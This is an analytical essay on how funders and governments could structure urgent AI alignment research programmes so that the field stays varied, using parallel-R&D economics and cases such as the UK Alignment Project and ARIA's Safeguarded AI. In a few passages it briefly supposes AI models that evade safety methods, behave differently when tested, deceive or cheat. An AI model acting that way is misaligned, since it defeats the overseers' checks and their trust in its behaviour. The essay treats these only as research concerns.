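In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond argued that companies will under-explore large areas of AI research because there is no obvious money in them. Governments could fund experiments in those areas, including very expensive ones, which would add to private research instead of duplicating it.

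Hammond's best example is interpretability. Companies train models to perform well, and an efficient model tends to use the same neuron for several unrelated purposes, which makes the model hard to understand. A company could instead train a less efficient model that was easier to understand. But apart from small demonstrations, he wrote, companies were not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that sacrificed performance for interpretability.

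Companies might neglect a useful method even if they care about safety. Suppose, for example, that there is an 80% chance that the current way of building AI continues and a 20% chance that something else replaces it. Researchers are considering two kinds of safety method.

| | Chance of working if the current way continues | Chance of working if it is replaced | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
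| Conventional method | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Unconventional method | 5% | 40% | 12% |

A company that wants one method for its next model should choose a conventional one. Suppose five companies each do this, and that, given which way of building AI wins, each method succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is about 78%. If one company chose an unconventional method instead, the chance would rise to about 80%, even though that method is much less likely to work than the one it replaced. Everyone would benefit, but the company that paid for it would probably get less for its money.

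The gain is only two percentage points, and it would disappear if the current way of building AI were almost certain to continue. Hammond's argument therefore depends on choosing neglected ideas that could work when the popular ones fail.

Events since 2023 have weakened part of his case. He called the lack of interpretability research a market failure, but interpretability has become the most common subject in the count of safety papers without a crash government programme. Theory, which has less commercial appeal, has received the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made.

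His point about very large experiments still holds. Resolution intends to run only small and medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs. A government with several billion dollars could train a costly model solely for researchers to study, and $160 million would cover little of the cost. Nearly all the papers in the count may concern models built for other purposes.

### Several funders, one of them very large

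The case against a government programme is that when there are several funders, an unusual idea needs only one of them to like it. Suppose five funders judge a proposal independently and each has a 20% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is 67%, compared with 20% if a single funder decides. Five funders who ask the same experts for advice will tend to agree, which brings the chance back towards 20%.

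Alignment research has more than one source of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving among the backers of the nonprofit laboratory's expansion. But Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now, and its expected commitments for 2026 are more than 30 times FAR.AI's total from all sources in 2025.

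Even without a crash programme, the field already has some features of one. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, has increased its spending very quickly because it thinks time is short. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving approved another $10 million in 12 days to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

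Quick decisions by individuals can allow more variety, because an unusual proposal has to convince two people instead of a committee. They also leave less time to notice a mistake. If the funder later slowed its spending, organisations that had expanded might have to make cuts, as many laboratories did after the NIH's budget stopped growing.

Resolution expects an influx of private money through the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but more of the field's money would come from the success of two AI companies. Those donors might happily fund research that criticises the companies, but they might also trust the methods and researchers they know from working there.

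A government programme would compete with all these funders for experienced people. Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, comparable to the 30 to 60 people who worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability in 2025. It drew its founders from the British institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. It admits it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers that new organisations need, and it doesn't plan to train beginners who need close supervision.

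Resolution's reasons for being large would also appeal to the director of a crash programme. Its founders think researchers progress faster when they work in the same place, and that separate organisations exchanging ideas every six months would have too few chances to learn from each other before superintelligence arrived. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. Resolution plans to keep its research varied by giving a few research directors wide freedom over their subjects and hiring. But they will all report to Irving, and theorists who once ran separate groups may come to share his view of what is promising.

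The government could concentrate power further than any charity can. Coefficient Giving can refuse to fund a researcher, but it can't make its preferred method a legal requirement, order companies to cooperate or control access to their models.

Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. A second large funder with different advisers would give those researchers another chance. The field is more open now than it would be if AI companies alone ran it, mainly because philanthropists have paid for research on theory and control. But that openness is fragile because so much depends on one charity's judgement. A government programme would probably widen the field if it judged proposals independently, but narrow it if it hired the same advisers and gave more money to the same organisations.

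### How to tell whether a programme widened the field

Each approach's share of the money or the researchers can be a misleading measure of how open the field is. Suppose six approaches have 50 experienced researchers each, and a government then pays for 100 more people to work on one of them.

| | Favoured approach | Each of the other five | Share of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 50 | 50 | 17% |
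| All 100 recruits are new to the field | 150 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 80 recruits come from the other approaches | 150 | 34 | 11% |

The two kinds of hiring produce similar shares, but the first takes nobody from the other approaches and the second takes almost a third of their people. So the most useful facts are how many people work on each approach and where the programme's recruits came from. Tsimerman's institute could widen the field by this measure, because it is looking for mathematicians who work on other subjects.

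Officials could also learn from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If most of those who missed out were still pursuing their ideas two years later with money from elsewhere, the programme would not have become the only way into the field. If most had switched to the programme's preferred method, it would probably have narrowed the field, even if its own grants looked varied.

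Other funders' reactions could also change how open the field stays. If the government took over a subject that Coefficient Giving had been funding, Coefficient Giving might move its money to neglected work, which would broaden the field, or follow the government's choices, which would narrow it. A study of only the programme's own grants would not capture either effect.

Researchers would also need to check whether the approaches shared a weakness. Warp Speed's vaccines did, because they all targeted the same protein. Three approaches that could fail for different reasons would be safer than six that relied on the same automated tests.

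Finally, comparing the field before and after the programme would not be enough to measure its effect, because private spending is rising so quickly that new approaches might appear anyway. Officials would need to count people and projects before announcing the programme, then compare the subjects it funded with similar ones it didn't, much as Gross and Sampat did for wartime medicine. Even this would be difficult in a small field, because a large grant for one subject can draw people away from the subjects used for comparison.

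## How could an urgent programme keep its options open?

A programme's managers decide how many approaches to fund, when to drop some of them, and whose advice to take. Richard Nelson, an economist who studied US Air Force projects while at the RAND Corporation, showed that urgency can be a reason to try more approaches.

### Paying for several attempts at once

Nelson illustrated the argument in 1961 with an imaginary fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) gives the figures. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which engineers can finish in another 20 months for $50 million. Otherwise they need another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, finish a good one if the tests reveal any, and drop the rest.

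| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | 64% | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | 78% | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | 92% | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | $80 million | 66 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of a good design by 24 percentage points. A good design saves $50 million, so the extra chance is worth $12 million on average. The aircraft is also ready about seven months sooner. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes at once is best. Prototypes beyond the third cost more than they save, because the Air Force probably already has a good design.

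Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Trying designs one after another is cheaper because the Air Force can stop at the first good one, but it is the slowest plan. It beats building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000. A tighter deadline therefore strengthens the case for working in parallel.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment meets the first two conditions. Work by a theory group or a small interpretability team also meets the third, but a method that researchers can test only by training a very large model does not. In his example, Nelson also assumes that 20 months of tests will reveal which designs are good, and no test of an alignment method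 is that reliable.

A programme can combine the two strategies by funding several approaches now and holding back money for a second round. Scherer calculated the best way to schedule research projects that each had a 1% chance of success. Running a second round only if the first failed was much more profitable than starting everything at once, while a third or fourth round added little. In one case, the best single round had 108 projects and a 66% chance of success. The best two-round plan had up to 174 projects and an 83% chance, but took 1.4 years on average instead of one. These figures assume that researchers learn nothing from the failures, and the case for a second round is stronger if they do learn.

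### Approaches that fail together

Suppose each approach to alignment has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then 66% with three approaches and 83% with five.

Now suppose the approaches all depend on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The assumption has a 40% chance of being false, and if it is, they all fail. If it is true, each approach has a 50% chance of working. A single approach still has a 30% chance of working overall, but adding more helps much less.

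| Approaches | Independent | Sharing one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 60% |

Adding more approaches that need the same assumption can't raise the programme's chance of success above 60%. Replacing one of its five approaches with one that doesn't need the assumption, and has its own 30% chance, would raise the programme's chance from 58% to 69%. The replacement would be worthwhile even if the new approach had only a 5% chance, but a review panel that ranked proposals by their individual chances would almost certainly reject such an approach.

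The hard part is finding out which assumptions the approaches share. Scherer warns that one organisation's projects may be correlated because it favours certain broad technical approaches. A director could ask every team to list what would have to be true for its method to work, then look for items that appear on most lists. This would catch assumptions researchers know they are making. A critic from another discipline might find some that they have missed.

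### How long to wait before choosing

Funding every approach indefinitely would also be a mistake, because money spent on a poor method can't improve a good one. The right time to choose depends partly on the deadline. In Arthur's simplest example, the next adopter's payoff is 10 + 0.1n from option A and 4 + 0.3n from option B, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of that option. Suppose each adoption is a research project and a director must put every project into the same option.

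| Projects before the deadline | Total payoff from A | Total payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 344 | 251 |
| 61 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

If there is time for only 30 projects, the director should commit to A immediately. If there is time for 100, B is much better, although its first projects will look disappointing.

But deadlines often move. Suppose the director commits to A for 30 projects and the government then pays for 70 more. Those 70 will produce about 1,152 if the director stays with A, which has already improved, and 1,005 if the director switches to B. Staying is the right decision, but the 100 projects will produce 390 less than if the director had chosen B at the start. After the first 30, switching produces more only if more than 91 projects remain. A series of short extensions could therefore keep A in place indefinitely, even if the director makes the best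 choice every time.

A method's influence may also last long after the programme ends. Developers already use older models to write training data for newer ones, and AI agents have begun to do alignment research, so the programme's method could shape systems that help to build their successors. A director who counts only the 30 projects before the deadline would choose A, even if another 70 projects' worth of later work will build on that choice.

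This is a strong objection to judging a method only by what it can deliver on time. The deadline still matters, because a safeguard that arrives after a dangerous system does no good. A programme could use the quicker method for the urgent task and keep a smaller team on the slower one. It should also make sure developers can train a new model without relying on data and judgements from the old one.

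The director in this example knows what both options will eventually be worth. *Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, extends Arthur's model to a government that knows one standard is better but not which. They find that a very impatient government, concerned only with present users, should immediately support the leading standard if its lead is large enough. A very patient government should wait until the leader is about to win and then support the one that is behind.

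The patient government's best policy is to halve the lead. If one standard is eight adoptions ahead, for example, the government should buy four of the other. The lead is some evidence that the first standard is better, so the government shouldn't erase it. But if that standard is better, it will probably still win, and the delay leaves time to find out if the early results were misleading.

Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that a government should be more patient about a technology that will last a long time. They contrast colour television, which policymakers in the 1950s could expect to be in use for decades, with digital audio tape, which had a short expected life. An alignment method might have a long or a short life. Someone who expects a new way of building AI to replace today's within five years has less reason to choose the slower option, unless it would also work on the replacement.

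A government that is neither very patient nor very impatient may do best to favour neither standard. In this simple model, a very patient government doesn't mind how long it waits. A crash programme is likely to be closer to the impatient case, so its director will have a defensible reason to back the leading approach.

### Narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans

Paul David named three difficulties for governments in such contests. The "narrow window" is the short period in which a modest intervention can still change the outcome. A government is a "blind giant" during that period because it has the most influence when it knows the least about the options. "Angry orphans" are people who invested in an option that the government's choice has left without support.

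David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, gives the general advice of "preserving open options for a longer period than impatient market agents would wish", and rejects the idea that governments should pick winners. A government should pay for better information before anyone makes a choice that will be hard to reverse, and spend more on it the harder the reversal would be.

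David doesn't recommend waiting for certainty. Suppose choosing the worse of two methods would cost £100 million and officials have no idea which is worse. They have a 50% chance of choosing wrongly, so the expected loss is £50 million. A year of tests would cut that chance to 20%, saving £30 million on average. If the delay cost £20 million, the tests would be worth it. If a second year cut the chance only to 15%, it would save £5 million and cost another £20 million, so officials should choose after the first year.

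David's advice is harder to apply to a crash programme than to a market. He wanted governments to restrain impatient buyers and sellers, but in a crash programme the government is the impatient party. Someone outside the programme, such as a legislature or an independent board, may have to insist on the extra tests.

If the programme drops an approach, doctoral students trained in it might keep defending it long after the evidence stopped supporting it, or leave the field and take their knowledge with them. The programme could pay them for another year to publish their code and failed experiments and to learn another method. People would then be less afraid of a decision to stop, and the approach would be easier to revive.

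Greenstein (1994), in *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors*, considers the argument that early users deserve their large influence because they risk being left with an unsupported technology. He replies that this risk doesn't show whether society will get the best technology. Similarly, alignment researchers who took up the subject before it was respectable took a career risk, but that isn't evidence that their methods are right.

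### Who should hold the money?

Governments can divide a programme's budget among separate agencies, so that a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes something like this for the United States. The National Science Foundation would make small, fast grants for basic research, while the defence and intelligence research agencies would run riskier programmes. Early-career researchers would manage some of the fast grants for fixed terms, which would keep the same few people from making every decision.

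Some evidence supports the fast grants. An assessment that Kraprayoon quotes linked an earlier NSF scheme to transformative results in more than 10% of its projects. But Kraprayoon also wants the White House science office and the NSF to give all the agencies common priorities, updated by an annual survey. This would reduce duplication but also make the agencies more likely to reject the same unusual proposal. A government that wants the benefit of separate funders has to accept that some will fund work the others consider a waste of money.

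An urgent programme could also reserve part of its budget for minority approaches. The US Air Force did something similar for aircraft in the 1970s, though perhaps not deliberately. It surprised observers by ordering about 60 military versions of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 instead of a Boeing design, and Cabral and Kretschmer report that this kept the DC-10 programme going for a while longer. Government funding can likewise keep a neglected research method going.

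Money reserved for alternatives to the leading approach can attract people who describe ordinary work as unusual, and it can support ideas that are unpopular because they are bad. Officials could reduce both problems by asking whether a proposal would still work if the leading approach's main assumption were false, rather than whether few people work on the idea. The reserve also needs protection from the director, who will be tempted to spend it on the leading approach when the deadline gets close.

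### Who should decide what works?

Managers can write down in advance how they will decide which approaches to stop funding so that they can concentrate on the rest. The director in Cowan's bandit problem dropped a method after two failures, and so had a 16% chance of abandoning one that succeeds 60% of the time. If the rule instead required ten trials and dropped the method only if fewer than four succeeded, that chance would fall to about 5%. The same rule would have about an 88% chance of dropping a method that succeeds only 20% of the time. The extra trials take time and money, but they keep a director from dropping a method because of a short run of bad results.

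A rule like this works only if the test is good. If teams know they need four successes on a particular benchmark, they will work on the benchmark, and the method that survives may be the one easiest to adapt to it. Rules also get out of date when AI develops faster than expected. Managers therefore need a way to change them, but somebody else should have to approve the change, or managers will change the rule whenever it would eliminate the director's favourite method.

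Outside evaluators are less committed to a programme's choices than its own staff. Zinder's committee found faults in the cancer virus programme that its contractors had little reason to report. But alignment is a small field, so a qualified outsider may have trained with the people under review or may hope for a grant from the programme. It could recruit some evaluators from neighbouring subjects and pay them from a separate budget. They would also need access to the models, or they could comment only on results the programme chose to show them.

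Adversarial review goes further by paying people to make a method fail. It suits alignment because a method that passes tests not designed to break it may still fail on a model that acts to evade it. But new methods are easy to break, so a programme that attacked every approach equally hard might keep only the most mature one. The programme would do better to attack the leading approach hardest and give researchers time to fix the faults in newer ones. Even then, reviewers can find only the kinds of failure they think to look for.

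With prizes, the government pays only for success. This works best when the goal is easy to check, such as proving or disproving a precise mathematical claim. The judges of a prize for "solving alignment" would in effect be choosing an approach. Prizes also favour people who can fund the work themselves, which in AI often means large companies. Smaller prizes for showing that a widely used assumption is false might do more to keep the field open, because critics can sometimes show this on a small budget.

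### When should a method become a standard?

Governments can also wait before making a promising method an official standard, though waiting can have drawbacks. For second-generation mobile networks, Europe required a single standard from early on, while the United States let several compete. Cabral and Kretschmer report that mobile phones at first spread faster in Europe, where customers could also use them more easily outside their own provider's area.

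Europe's early advantages later faded. Both competing standards for third-generation networks were based on CDMA, a technology that the American contest had helped to identify. One comparison can't show which policy was better overall, but it does show that an early standard can serve its first users well without being the best basis for the next generation.

Delay in AI risks worse harm than poor telephone coverage, because companies may release dangerous systems while officials compare methods. The companies may also all adopt the same method without being told to. As a compromise, officials could require a result, such as a low rate of some harmful behaviour, and let companies choose how to achieve it. This works only if the result can be measured reliably. If it can't, officials could require the best available method but give the requirement an expiry date, so that its supporters have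 to make the case for it again.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition because, by its count, the field's largest philanthropic funder had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work the year before. The project illustrates how the devices work.

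*The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists 16 backers, including the institute itself, Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, investors, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the eventual £27 million total. In the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's vice-president for research, Mia Glaese, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

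The UK AI Security Institute's call for proposals was unusually broad. Its agenda, *Our priority research areas*, aims both to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. The agenda arranges its questions by academic discipline and invites proposals for work it doesn't mention. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists cryptography, computational complexity theory, cognitive science and benchmark design among the priorities. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

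UK AISI reported receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects in eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was £450,000 each.

Three of the winners show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible.
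- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI remembers could shape its behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict and steer.

These projects would probably fail for different reasons. The first depends on the checker being reliable, the second on AI systems responding to incentives as the theory predicts, and the third on the mathematics still working at a useful scale. They make a better portfolio than three ways of training a model on the same tests, by the measure that matters most in the arithmetic above.

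Although the projects vary, the sixteen backers shared one selection process, so a proposal that its reviewers disliked got nothing from any of them through the scheme. The institute's staff also helped applicants explain more clearly how their work would make a difference. That probably improved the proposals, but it may also have made them more alike.

The UK AI Security Institute names seven expert advisers. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, emphasise provable guarantees, while others work on cognitive science or on controlling misaligned models. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation won a grant. This shows how hard it is to find advisers in a small field who have no stake in the result, though it doesn't mean he had any say in the award. Separate government and charitable funders can also rely on some of the same people. Geoffrey Irving was the institute's chief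 scientist when the project began and now leads Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds.

The project's greatest weakness may be that it wasn't repeated promptly. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but the institute later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It did expect to offer other academic grants. Researchers who narrowly missed the first round could not count on another chance. Without a second round, the funder also loses the chance to use lessons from the first 60 projects.

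### One bet that changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, also funded a narrower programme. *Safeguarded AI* describes a budget of £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total, for a single family of methods based on mathematical modelling and proof.

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check the actions of other AIs against a mathematical model of the world. ARIA wanted it to provide the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would test the results in real industries. The programme's designers hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade countries to require powerful AI to operate through gatekeepers.

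In late 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the next stage of the AI-training work shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled thinking that the competition would probably have no winners. A colleague asked why they didn't simply stop it, and the agency's chief executive agreed to the cancellation during a call.

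Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the mathematical tools. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, later replaced Dalrymple as director. By May 2026 she considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned towards making software and infrastructure harder to attack. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of industrial projects, but let the existing ones finish.

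The managers showed impressive flexibility. They compared their forecasts with measurements of AI progress, admitted the forecasts were wrong, and moved almost a third of the budget without waiting for a committee. The change hurt people who had prepared applications.

The programme changed its aim but kept funding the same approach, mathematical proof. If proof turns out to be a poor way to make advanced AI safe, better proof tools won't correct the mistake, and nobody in the programme was assigned to develop an alternative. The new aim is also further from alignment, because a proof that a program has no security holes is valuable and can be checked, but it doesn't show that an AI system has the goals its developers intended.

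ARIA's bet is easier to defend as one part of a larger portfolio. Britain was also funding the Alignment Project at the time, and companies were paying for most of the experimental work. A concentrated programme can increase the variety of research if it backs something that others neglect. If a crash programme with most of the field's money had made the same bet, it would have reduced that variety.

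Some of ARIA's newer plans include useful checks. The 2026 call for security projects had a separate track for adversarial evaluation, and Ammann publishes a list of questions that could change the programme's direction, including whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes much more capable. The programme is due to end in 2027, so its managers will have to decide soon which of its tools deserve outside support.

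### Planning to stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the 2025 proposal for a government project to build AGI, recommends that leaders keep open the larger option of abandoning rapid development altogether if they find that they can't make the system safe.

To know when to do that, they would keep assessing how hard alignment is. The problem would look easier if methods kept reducing deception and cheating as models grew, and harder if those methods stopped working. Technical teams would report to the leadership regularly, and also whenever they substantially increased the computing power behind a model or a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.

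The proposal lets several groups interrupt the project. Staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and work could pass certain checkpoints only if somebody made a positive case that it was safe. Congress would authorise a board of technical experts to block decisions such as training a new model. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be assessing their own work. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue for them anonymously, and the process would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it.

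The proposal also recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This is sensible, but a merger would reduce the number of approaches being pursued, and the proposal doesn't say how much evidence should be required first. All the teams would also work for a project whose main purpose is to build AGI, so its leaders would have an incentive to judge a method promising too early if it let the next model go ahead on schedule.

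Trying separate approaches would help the project judge more reliably how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is solvable in the time available and that, if it is, each approach independently has a 50% chance of working. If the project tries one approach and it fails, the chance that alignment is solvable falls only to 43%. If it tries five and they all fail, the chance falls to about 4%, which is a much better reason to stop. But if the five shared an assumption, their failure might mean only that the assumption was false, and the leaders could abandon a problem that another approach would have solved.
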